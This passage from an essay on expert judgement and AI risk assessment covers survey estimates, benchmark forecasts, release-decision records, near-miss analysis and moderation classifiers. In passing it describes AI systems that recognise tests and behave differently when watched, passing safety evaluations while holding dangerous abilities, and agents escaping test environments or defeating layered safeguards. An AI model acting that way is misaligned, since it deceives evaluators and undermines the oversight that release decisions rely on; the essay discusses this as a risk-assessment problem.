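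The panel agreed more about who is exposed to the risks and who should deal with them. It rated users of AI and the general public as the most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose systems. Saeri and colleagues point out that disagreement about vulnerability is mostly about facts, whereas disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. Later evidence could therefore show which experts were right about vulnerability, but not which were right about responsibility.

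### Whether the percentages are probabilities

Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". There are several reasons to take that warning seriously.

The definition of a catastrophe covers very different events. According to Murray and colleagues, estimates of the damage from cybercrime already run to hundreds of billions of dollars. An expert who expected AI to add moderately to that over five years could reasonably assign some probability to "catastrophic" without expecting anybody to die. Another expert might have been thinking of an engineered pandemic. The average of their two answers is not the probability of either event. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage each year. They acknowledge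 that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10 per cent.

The answer format may also have raised the figures. An expert who had no idea could spread her points evenly over the five levels, which would give catastrophe a 20 per cent chance. If a quarter of the experts did that and the rest gave catastrophe no points, the average would be 5 per cent. No risk on the list averaged below 5 per cent, which is a little suspicious given how varied the list is. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so somebody could check how many experts answered this way.

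The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. People who volunteer for a long survey about AI risk are probably more concerned about it than those who do not, and people may be especially concerned about the risks they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did.

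One defence of the figures is that the panel's averages are broadly within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. This is a loose standard, because an estimate of 10 per cent would meet it even if the platforms' estimate were 1 per cent. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. But one of them counted only events that kill at least 800 million people, so the comparison can't show whether the panel was too pessimistic.

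Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 24 figures as if the risks were independent, because they are probably linked. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, there would be an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in that time. Some of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI-assisted biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

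The expected number of catastrophic risks, however, does not depend on whether they are linked. Adding the probabilities for eighteen risks at 10 per cent or more and six at 5 per cent or more gives at least 2.1. If the panel's averages are right and governments and companies carry on as they are, at least about two of the 24 risks should, on average, turn catastrophic by late 2030. If none does, the panel will look too pessimistic, but its averages could still be right if the risks are closely linked, because there could then be a large chance of no catastrophes and a small chance of many.

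Despite their own warning, Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite American guidelines on dam safety. Dam engineers' probabilities are supposed to reflect how often dams fail, so the comparison assumes a calibration that the panel's figures lack. The argument could still hold if the panel's estimates were ten times too high, because a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths would be alarming. It is much weaker if most of the experts had financial losses in mind rather than deaths.

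The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, since a general tendency to exaggerate would raise every percentage. But the intervals for the top five overlap considerably. The order also depends on the question asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth for severity.

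### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check these panels' forecasts of catastrophe, but some expert predictions about AI capabilities can already be compared with results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, asked about a virology benchmark in its 2025 study of AI and biological risk. Most of the experts expected AI to match human specialists on it years later than it did. A later panel at the same institute gave a median forecast that AI would score 14 per cent on a hard coding benchmark in 2026, and an AI system later scored 33 per cent. The second comparison is rougher, because the forecast and the score may not cover the same set of problems.

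Two misses are a small sample, and people are more likely to talk about a surprising miss than a forecast that was about right. But experts could easily fall behind. Murray and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. By October 2025, the best score they used was 55 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An expert who had last looked closely at these systems a year earlier would have been badly out of date.

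These experts expected AI to reach this capability later than it did, but their estimates of harm could still be too high or too low. Suppose a virologist thinks that no AI system will match specialists on the benchmark before 2030, and that such a system would create a 2 per cent yearly chance of a serious attack. If one arrives in 2025, then by her own reasoning her risk estimate for the years in between was too low. The 2 per cent may also be wrong, and the benchmark score doesn't show in which direction. It is too high if most would-be attackers fail because they can't grow a virus in a laboratory and the AI doesn't help with that, but it may be too low if the AI can also coach them through the laboratory work.

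SaferAI's method copes well with this kind of mistake. Its experts estimate what would follow if a system could solve a certain task, without having to predict when that will happen. If a system solves the task sooner than anyone expected, the analyst can look up the estimate for it. The method reaches its limit when AI systems can solve the hardest task on the benchmark, because the experts have no harder task to consider.

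The Delphi study is more exposed to error because its questions covered a fixed period. To estimate how likely a catastrophe was by 2030, an expert had to judge both how soon AI systems would become dangerous and how much harm would follow. If she expected dangerous systems too late but overestimated the harm, her errors may have partly cancelled out, and neither would be visible in the final percentage.

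### Few people to ask and little to check against

Experts may be slow about AI because they know the hazard much better than the technology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at which 22 specialists discussed how to estimate AI risks. They thought that meaningful estimates need people who understand both the hazard and AI, and that such people are very rare. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote the paper, so the field is partly assessing its own methods here. Murray and colleagues suspect that the shortage is worse in biology than in cybersecurity, because biology has less in common with AI.

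Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread. In the meantime, superforecasters might fill some of the gap, since they have done as well as specialists on some questions. The workshop's participants were unsure whether this would hold for technical questions, such as how much a particular AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack. Another option is to have an AI researcher judge what a system can do and a virologist judge what somebody could do with it. SaferAI's questions only partly allow this, because they describe the system by the hardest task it can solve, and the expert still has to work out what else such a system could do.

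Jackson and colleagues also argue that researchers rely on experts partly because existing tests of AI systems measure the wrong things. Most benchmarks are simplified so that researchers can run the same test on different systems, whereas a real attack has many steps and a defender who reacts. Experts therefore have to guess how benchmark results relate to real attacks. Better tests would replace some of those guesses with measurements, as Morgan recommends whenever there is time to do the research.

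Models of AI catastrophe risk can't be checked against past events the way flood models can, because there are no records of AI catastrophes and near misses are poorly documented. Risk models are usually validated by waiting for outcomes, but these models are meant to help prevent those outcomes.

An analyst can partly check the estimates by changing one at a time and seeing how much the final figure moves. If doubling the number of gangs hardly changes the figure, the exact number isn't worth debating. She can also see whether different experts' answers lead to the same ranking of the factors. These checks help identify which errors would affect the result most, but they can't establish whether the estimates are correct.

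Researchers can also build several models on different assumptions. Two models might estimate the annual damage at $100 million and $2 billion but agree that one safeguard would help more than another, which may be enough for a company choosing between them. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement can matter more for decisions than getting the total right. It is still a weaker check than a comparison with real events, because two methods that agree may both be wrong, as Murray and colleagues note about their own cross-checks.

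A better check is to have experts predict the result of an experiment. In an uplift study, researchers give novices a task such as breaking into a test network, let some of them use an AI system, and compare the results. Experts could record their estimates beforehand. If they expect AI to raise the success rate from 10 to 40 per cent and it rises only to 15, they learn that they overestimated its effect on that step. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for such studies in advance. These studies can't test experts' estimates of how many criminals would try or how much damage they would do.

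To check those estimates, researchers would have to track real crime. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that each gang will attempt substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think security firms would notice the increase. But the number of attacks could rise for other reasons, and AI systems will keep changing while researchers are counting. Comparing the results with a world without AI is also getting harder because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, once attackers use AI routinely, few attacks will show what they could have done without it.

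Workshop participants also wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each estimate and the evidence for them, so that a reviewer can tell when an assumption no longer holds. The release panel could do this with little extra work. A member who puts the chance of serious misuse at 2 per cent might record her assumption that no system can work unsupervised for more than a few hours. When a system works unsupervised for a week, the company will know that her estimate is out of date, even if nothing has gone wrong.

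## Learning from past decisions when the risk is new

Suppose none of the hundred systems in the panel's archive could work unsupervised for more than a few hours, and the company now builds one that can work alone for a week. The rules induced from the archive will still produce a verdict, but it can't reflect the panel's view on whether a week of unsupervised work is acceptable, because the panel has never had to decide that.

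The points formula for the ten reviews gave a system four points for failing the danger test, two for having no outside testing and one for open access, and a total of five or more meant a hold. The analyst could add a column for "works alone for more than a day", but every old file would have "no" in it. Giving a "yes" zero points, five points or a hundred would leave all the old scores unchanged, so the archive gives no reason to prefer one value over another. Statistical software usually ignores such a column, as ID3 does, which amounts to choosing zero. If the new system passed the danger test, had outside testing and would be open to the public, it would then score one point and be released, however long it can work alone.

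This is a simple case of distribution shift, and the analyst can easily guard against it by setting the program to give no verdict on any file with a value outside the range found in the archive. This works only if the form has a column for the new ability. If the company designed the form before anybody thought about systems working alone, it won't have that column, and the program will treat the new file as ordinary.

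A file can also look ordinary because one of its entries no longer means what it used to. For years, "passed the danger test" may have meant that a system lacked the dangerous ability, but a system that recognises tests might pass despite having that ability. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised this concern about benchmarks in general. Checking for values outside the usual range would not catch the problem, because "passed" is the most common entry in the archive.

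Performance can drop sharply from one benchmark to another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that QwenGuard, a program that screens images for breaches of a safety policy, scored 84.6 out of 100 on its own benchmark but only 43.6 and 36.0 on others. Part of the gap may arise because the other benchmarks define "unsafe" differently, in which case QwenGuard could have been applying its own policy correctly. Either way, the first score alone would have been a poor guide to how it would do on the other benchmarks.

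### What a clean record can rule out

Even if its rules may not carry over, the panel might still take comfort from its results. Suppose it has released thirty systems and none has caused serious harm. If each release independently had the same chance p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless releases in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, and any higher p would make a clean record even less likely.

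For more than about twenty releases, the limit is close to 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ and e⁻³ is about 0.05. After thirty releases without harm, the chance of harm could therefore still be as high as about 10 per cent per release. The approximation is poor for very short records, so the first three rows of this table use the exact formula.

| Comparable releases, none harmful | Upper limit on the chance of harm per release |
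|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company that released ten systems a year would need 300 years to bring the limit down to one in a thousand. The true chance of harm may be far lower than the limit, but the record alone can't show that it is. A single harmful release among the thirty would raise the limit to about 15 per cent.

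Counting conversations instead of releases would still leave room for disasters. A billion harmless conversations would put the limit at three in a billion, but if the company expects another billion next year, that limit allows about three disasters. The conversations are also not independent trials. Most of them are about recipes and spreadsheets, and a skilled person who wanted to do serious damage may not yet have used the system.

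All of these figures depend on the assumption that the releases are comparable, which is hard to defend when each system is more capable than the last. If the chance of harm grew by a tenth with every release, thirty harmless releases could not rule out a 29 per cent chance of harm from the thirty-first. If only the last three systems could work alone for a day, the panel has three comparable cases, and the upper limit on the chance of harm from such systems is 63 per cent.

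The danger does not necessarily rise with capability, since safeguards also improve. But Jackson and colleagues warn that continuous improvements in AI systems can suddenly shift the probabilities of harm. The panel would have to use its understanding of the new system to argue that the safeguards have kept pace, because thirty older systems with older safeguards are weak evidence of whether they have.

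### The public record of release decisions

An outside analyst could try to learn from the published decisions of frontier AI developers. These companies publish system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for a new system, and some publish broader risk reports. These documents are detailed, but they cover only a few years and include few decisions about the most dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings are an example. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated a launch as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. A developer may give a system a high rating because tests showed a dangerous ability or because the tests failed to rule one out. An induction program given only the rating would treat both cases the same.

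In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, and began a limited release two days later. The category therefore started with one case, which fits both the rule "Release Critical systems if access to their strongest abilities is limited" and the broader rule "Release Critical systems". Even if the release never causes serious harm, one such case rules out only a chance of harm above 95 per cent.

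Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. As with the panel's forty holds, nobody will learn what the public would have experienced if the release had gone ahead.

The standard behind the decisions can also change. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Experts making decisions before and after that date were therefore answering somewhat different questions.

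Suppose the release panel had a similar change of policy halfway through its archive. The analyst would find pairs of files with the same features and opposite verdicts, which would look like inconsistency if the dates were missing. If the analyst added a column for the date, ID3 might produce the rule "Hold if the review took place before February". That rule describes the past correctly but wouldn't help predict verdicts after the next change. The analyst would need to read the two policies, or ask the people who rewrote them why they changed their minds.

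Combining several companies' decisions would make the record longer, but it would also mix their standards. Jackson and colleagues observe that most companies' thresholds are qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons. Companies may interpret such a phrase differently, so one may release a system while another holds back an equally dangerous one. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a wider lack of stable scientific consensus and attribute it to the pace of technological change. They add that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management, in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular hazard.

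Regulation may eventually produce a better record of decisions. California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to publish risk assessments and defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A shared definition would make decisions easier to compare across companies, though it would not make this year's system comparable with last year's.

### Incident databases

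Incident records are a second source of cases. Researchers keep public databases such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker, and security firms publish reports on attacks. An analyst can use these to give a risk model realistic starting figures, or to "backtest" the model by running it on past years and comparing its output with what happened.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop saw several problems with this. Developers tend to publicise successes more than failures, so the cases that reach a database are not a fair sample. Many entries record that something happened but omit which tools the attacker used or what the AI system did. Damage estimates also vary widely between sources. If one source puts the cost of an attack at $2 million and another at $20 million, we can't tell whether a model that predicts $6 million is accurate.

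It is also hard to establish how much AI contributed to an incident. Public lists of software flaws typically leave out AI's part in an attack even when other sources have confirmed it. Suppose attackers use AI in thirty of every hundred break-ins, but investigators notice it in only ten. If the investigators get better at spotting it and notice it in twenty the next year, the recorded rate of AI-assisted attacks will double even though the actual rate has stayed the same.

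Incident databases also rarely record how often people used the systems without trouble. If incidents double while use triples, each use has become safer, but the database will seem to show the opposite. These are good reasons not to calculate rates from such records. A single well-documented incident can still be useful, because it proves that something is possible and may point to a feature that the panel's form should include.

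### Near misses in nuclear power

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives OpenAI's account, and *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure. The break-ins were real, but they were near misses compared with the catastrophes that expert panels worry about. Because they happened during testing, an archive that recorded only how systems behaved after release would omit them.

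Nuclear regulators have a systematic way to learn from such events. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has reviewed faults and mishaps at American reactors and calculated how close each came to damaging the core. The programme classes a mishap as a precursor if the chance of core damage, given what had already gone wrong, was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

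The calculation uses an event tree, a diagram that starts with a mishap and branches according to whether each safety system works. Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of event trees to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the commission published in 1975. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply. If the emergency generators have a one in 50 chance of failing, and the last cooling pump then has a one in 20 chance of failing too, the mishap has a one in a thousand chance of damaging the core. It gets that score even if the generators started at once and nobody was in danger.

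We can learn much more from an accident-free record by scoring its near misses. Suppose a group of reactors has run for a combined thousand years without an accident. By the 3/n formula, the yearly chance of an accident per reactor could still be as high as three in a thousand. If the regulator found ten mishaps in that time, each with a one in a thousand chance of core damage, those chances add up to 0.01 expected accidents, or one in 100,000 per reactor per year. This estimate is about three hundred times lower than that upper limit, but it depends on accurate failure rates for generators and pumps and a thorough search for mishaps.

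Engineers can estimate those failure rates because many plants have similar generators and test them regularly. Nobody has comparable figures for the barriers that remain after an AI agent escapes from a test environment, such as the chance that staff notice in time or that an outside company's defences hold. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods also assume that engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. An AI system with open-ended abilities may fail in a way that nobody put on the tree, and its output may hide the error.

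The barriers may not fail independently either. If three safeguards each stop nine in ten escape attempts, and their failures are unrelated, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But an agent clever enough to defeat one safeguard may be clever enough to defeat them all, and then the figure could be close to one in ten. A more capable AI system could weaken every barrier at once, whereas a better pump doesn't make a generator more likely to fail.

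A developer can still use the first half of the nuclear method. For every escape, it can record which barriers failed, which one stopped the agent, and whether that barrier would have stopped a more capable system. The developer can learn something important this way without estimating a probability, for example that the last barrier held only because an engineer happened to be looking at the right screen.

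### Content safety, where cases are plentiful

Past decisions are much more useful for routine content safety, where the task is to decide whether a post, an advertisement or a chatbot's answer breaks a written policy. Platforms make an enormous number of these decisions. The right answer is whatever the policy requires, so a trained moderator can usually supply it for any item, even one the platform has taken down. Missing outcomes, which are a problem for the release panel, are therefore rare here.

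Content safety involves a similar choice between the two ways of recording expertise. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier, a program that sorts content into safe and unsafe, learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled. It isn't given the policy and has to infer it from the labels, much as ID3 infers the panel's rules. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, read a policy that the user supplies and reason about whether an item breaks it. Experts have to state the rules, but they can change them without retraining the model.

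Policy-reading models have also learned from past decisions, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool it based the approach on, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. This taught Safety Reasoner how to apply a policy, so it can try to apply one it has never seen.

Such models' scores depend heavily on how strict the test is. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models judged each item against several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy. The larger model got 46.3 per cent of items right, and Safety Reasoner got 52.2 per cent. These scores look worse than they are, because a model applying ten policies would score about 46 per cent if it were right about 93 per cent of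 the time on each one.

The larger model scored 82.9 and 79.3 on two easier public tests. These are F1 scores, which are out of 100 and combine precision (the share of flagged items that break the policy) and recall (the share of policy-breaking items that the model flags). OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but it gives no figures.

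*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026), a paper from Meta, compares two models for detecting misleading advertisements, whose landing pages don't deliver what the advertisement promises. One model had only the policy in its instructions, and the other was trained on about 120,000 labelled advertisements. On a test set of about 2,000 advertisements that specialists had checked, the two were almost equally good at finding misleading ones. But the model with only the policy wrongly flagged nearly half of the legitimate advertisements, compared with about a quarter for the trained model. A larger model had supplied most of the training labels, so the trained model was partly learning from another model's decisions.

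Giving a model both the policy and some similar past decisions can also help. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that pick an answer from a list instead of writing one. The models had to identify which rule, if any, each item broke. Jev improved on all three tests when it also saw the five most similar past cases and their outcomes. Laya improved on two and got slightly worse on the third, so the benefit of precedents depends partly on the model.

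Jev's scores on Reddit's rules were close to what a program would get by always answering "no rules broken". That program would have scored 50 per cent, because half of the Reddit comments broke no rule. On the published test set, Jev scored 48.4 per cent with the written rules alone and 53.6 per cent with past cases added.

### When the policy changes

A policy change is a harder test for a classifier because its training labels go out of date. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Moderators sorted the posts into four risk levels, then applied a revised policy with new exemptions, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

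For each new post, the researchers' own system, CaseLaw, finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of past decisions. Each one that is similar enough counts as a vote on the risk level. To change the policy, moderators relabel the affected posts in the library. The table compares CaseLaw with a model that had only the policy and with a conventionally trained classifier. It also includes the results from the other two studies.

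| Test | Written policy only | With past decisions | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate advertisements (Ahmed and colleagues) | 64.1 | 75.3 | F1 |
| Misleading advertisements | 91.8 | 92.9 | F1 |
| Rules of six Reddit communities (Mazzoni and Failla, Jev) | 52.7% | 65.1% | Exact rule |
| Reddit rules, published test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | Exact rule |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | Exact rule |
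| Xiaohongshu posts, original policy (Lu and colleagues) | 49.8% | 76.6% for the classifier, 83.9% for CaseLaw | Average recall over four levels |
| Xiaohongshu posts, revised policy | 46.1% | 65.6% for the classifier, 82.8% for CaseLaw | Average recall over four levels |

When the policy changed, the classifier lost 11 percentage points and CaseLaw lost about one. But only CaseLaw was given labels that followed the new policy. If the changes were spread evenly, moderators had to relabel about 8,000 of the 40,000 posts in CaseLaw's library. A classifier retrained on the same new labels might have recovered much of its loss. The experiment shows that updating a library of cases works without retraining, which is convenient, but people still have to apply the new policy to thousands of old posts.

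The model with only the written policy lost less than four points, though it was the least accurate before and after. It seems to have been poor at applying any policy to these posts, where the hostility is often implied.

Other tests confirm that reading a policy is harder than it sounds. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation and a list of rules and asked which rules the conversation broke. The rules were independent at the first of three difficulty levels, and exceptions and conditions linked them at the second. At the third, the researchers rewrote the policy using invented concepts defined in the policy itself.

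| | Independent rules | Linked rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A model had to find exactly the right set of broken rules, typically about six, so one mistake counted as a complete failure. Other language models had supplied the reference answers by majority vote. Experts agreed with more than 90 per cent of those they checked, so some apparent failures may be errors in the reference answers. Even so, the drop from left to right is steep. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, and missed the context that ruled it out. Asking about one rule at a time helped gpt-oss-safeguard a lot with linked rules, but much less with invented concepts.

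Training a model specifically to read policies does not remove the problem. The smaller version of one such model, *AdaGuard* (2026), was right 89.3 per cent of the time on its developers' own test. The larger version did slightly better on that test, but was right only 76.8 per cent of the time on a different collection of rules.

### When a new kind of harm appears

None of these experiments tested a harm that was new to everybody. Lu and colleagues changed the rules but kept the same posts. Zhang and colleagues changed the concepts, but the underlying misconduct was still of familiar kinds. The evidence on which method adapts better is therefore indirect.

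Written policies can be updated faster than classifiers. If people start using a new kind of fraud on Monday, a platform can describe it in its policy on Tuesday, but a classifier can't be trained to detect it until there are enough labelled examples. According to *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for applying written policies, fixed lists of harms are hard to keep up to date as new ones emerge. OpenAI reports that policy reading does especially well when a harm is changing quickly or examples are scarce. OpenAI developed the tool, so independent confirmation would be welcome, but the claim is plausible because a classifier can't learn about a new harm without examples.

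OpenAI's own practice shows that this speed can require a lot of computing power. When it launches a new system, it often begins with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of all the computing power. To reduce this in areas such as biology, a small classifier first picks out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner, the policy-reading model, examines only that. The classifier could miss a new harm, in which case Safety Reasoner would not examine it.

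A language model can also use a written policy to generate the missing examples. Ahmed and colleagues trained a version of their system without any real misleading advertisements. Instead, a language model used the policy to write descriptions of misleading variants of legitimate advertisements, such as one whose landing page contradicts the offer. After three rounds of training, this version scored 93.6 on misleading advertisements, compared with 93.7 for the version that had seen real ones. The result is impressive, but misleading advertising has a long history, and the language model had presumably been trained on many descriptions of it. Nobody has shown that a model can generate realistic examples of a harm that has never occurred.

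A library of cases has a different advantage because it can show when an item is unfamiliar. CaseLaw sends a post to a human moderator if no past case is similar enough to count in the vote. A new kind of fraud may reach a person before anybody has written a rule about it, provided that it doesn't closely resemble something harmless. The release panel could likewise measure how far a new system's file is from its nearest neighbours in the archive, and not use the induced rules beyond a certain distance.

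A platform that faces a new harm will probably do best to write a policy immediately, expect many mistakes, and have moderators check the doubtful items. Within weeks it may have thousands of new decisions it can use to correct the policy or train a classifier, and it can restore most of the posts it wrongly removed. A panel that reviews ten systems a year would have only a handful of decisions by the time the next kind of system arrived, and it can't undo a disaster.

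## Combining interviews with decision records

A platform that writes a policy for a new kind of fraud, then corrects it using its moderators' decisions, is combining the two methods. The release panel has even more reason to do so, because its archive is small and its senior members have not left yet. The company mainly has to decide when to involve those members. It can ask them to correct rules that a program has learned, consult them whenever the rules produce an error, or start from their estimates and adjust them as data arrives.

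### Letting the expert correct induced rules

With a hundred files, the work might go like this:

1. The analyst sets aside thirty files and runs an induction program on the other seventy.
2. A panel member reads each induced rule alongside the files it covers, including any that it gets wrong.
3. She deletes rules that make no sense to her, changes others and adds any that are missing.
4. The program applies her version to the seventy files, so that she can see which verdicts have changed and revise her rules again.
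5. The analyst tests the original rules and the corrected ones on the thirty held-out files.

In the ten-review example, the program could not tell whether the panel cared about outside testing, limited access or both. The member can say which in a minute. Her answer is a prediction about a kind of case she has never decided, so it could be wrong, but it is a better guide than the order of the columns. She can also add the rule against systems that help with biological weapons, which does not appear in the files. That rule can't be tested against the record, but it will at least be written down.

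The record catches her slips in return, such as the odd rainfall condition in the soybean study.

Webb, Wells and Zheng (1999), in *Experimental evaluation of integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition*, used a program called The Knowledge Factory to compare building expert systems with and without machine learning. They found that combining machine learning with knowledge acquisition could make the finished rules more accurate and shorten development time. Users found the combined approach easier and expected the resulting systems to be more accurate.

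The measured accuracy also improved, which is stronger evidence than users' expectations, since people can be confident in bad rules. The result supports giving experts an induction program. A company with a good archive would also want to know how much an expert adds to what the program can learn alone, because her corrections could make the rules worse. She might delete an odd-looking rule that works, or keep a spurious one that sounds sensible. Testing on the thirty held-out files would reveal only a large mistake. If the original rules matched 26 of the panel's decisions and the corrected ones matched 24, the difference could easily be chance.

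This combination deals with ties, missing rules and obvious nonsense. It does nothing about the missing outcomes of the forty held systems.

### Asking only when the program is wrong

In the method above, the expert has to review a whole set of rules at once. Paul Compton, a computer scientist in Sydney, and his colleague Jansen devised "ripple-down rules", which require much less work from her. The program starts with a few simple rules and applies them to real cases right away. The expert steps in only when she disagrees with a verdict. She compares the new case with earlier ones that fell under the same rule and names a feature that distinguishes it from them. The program then adds an exception to the rule for cases with that feature.

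Suppose the release panel starts with the rule "Release a system that passed the danger test".

1. System K passed, so the program's verdict is "release", but the panel holds it. A member compares K's file with those of earlier systems released under the rule. She points out that K behaves differently when watched, and the program adds an exception for such systems.
2. System L also passed and also behaves differently when watched, so the verdict is "hold", but the panel releases it. Only K has fallen under the exception so far, so the member just has to compare L with K. She explains that L merely becomes more polite when watched, and the program adds an exception to the exception.
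3. System M passed and behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, so the verdict is "release". The panel holds it because it can work alone for a week. The form has no box for this, so the member adds one and fills it in for the earlier systems released under the rule.

The rules now look like this:

- Release a system that passed the danger test.
  - Exception: hold it if it behaves differently when watched.
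    - Exception: release it if only its manners change.
  - Exception: hold it if it can work alone for more than a day.

Each correction can affect only cases that would otherwise fall under one existing rule. When the member dealt with L, for example, she could not accidentally change the verdict on a system that behaves the same when watched. In an ordinary set of if–then rules, a small change can have large effects elsewhere, so the set gets harder to maintain as it grows.

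In *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, Gaines and Compton show how this worked in thyroid diagnosis. The program misdiagnosed a patient who had low thyroid hormone readings and high thyroid-stimulating hormone. Only one earlier patient had fallen under the same rule. The new patient differed in three relevant ways: she was ill, was not marked as ovulatory, and had an extra borderline hormone reading. The expert chose illness as the condition for the new rule, but could have made the rule narrower by requiring all three differences.

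The original thyroid program had been in routine use since 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It had grown to about 650 rules and become hard to maintain. Compton and Jansen rebuilt it with about 550 simpler ripple-down rules, and the rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour. At that rate, 550 rules take 55 hours. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, since people rebuilding a program already know a lot about what it has to do.

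A later program called PEIRS, which wrote comments on chemical pathology reports, started from scratch. In nine months of operation, a staff pathologist added more than 950 rules, about five per working day. He did this as part of his normal duties and did not need to know how to program. However, a report that needed several comments could require duplicate rules. An Australian company later used the same method to build a commercial product, LabWizard, which clinical laboratories use routinely.

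These results show that the method is fast and that a busy expert will put up with it. They are weaker evidence that the comments were medically right, because a rule counts as wrong only when the pathologist disagrees with it. Ripple-down rules are therefore designed to match the expert's judgment, and will reproduce any mistake the expert makes consistently.

Experts get better questions from this method than from most interviews. Surgeons who describe a procedure from memory leave out many of their decisions, but a pathologist with two patients' results in front of her only has to say how they differ. She may still name a plausible difference that did not affect her judgement. If so, a later case may reveal the mistake, and she can add another exception.

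The expert can also add a feature nobody had thought to record, as the panel member did for System M. Gaines and Compton point out that a program learning from a fixed set of features cannot do this. Letting the expert add features is the best answer so far to Bloomfield's complaint that induction depends on somebody choosing the right features in advance.

However, an expert has to keep reading the program's verdicts. If the panel had come to trust the program and stopped checking, it would have released System M. Corrections would also come slowly. A laboratory produces enough reports to correct its rules every day, whereas a panel that reviews ten systems a year can make at most ten corrections in that time. The company could speed up the corrections by running the hundred old files through the program in date order while a departing member explains each error. The member should judge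 each file before seeing the old decision, so that she doesn't simply defend it.

Gaines and Compton suggest that experts write most of the rules at first, while data is scarce and the useful features are unclear, and that induction takes over once there is a large database. Their induction program, Induct, checks each rule by calculating how often randomly chosen cases would do at least as well. The rule "Release a system that passed the danger test" applies to five of the ten reviews and is right in all five. But the panel released seven of the ten systems, so five random picks would all be releases 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). Ten reviews are too few to support even the most obvious rule very firmly, so the panel would have to rely on its experts for much longer than a laboratory would.

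### Updating an expert's estimate

Sometimes a company needs a probability rather than the verdict that rules give. It can start with an expert's estimate, called a prior, and use Bayes' rule to adjust it as evidence arrives. The adjustment depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if one possibility were true than if another were.

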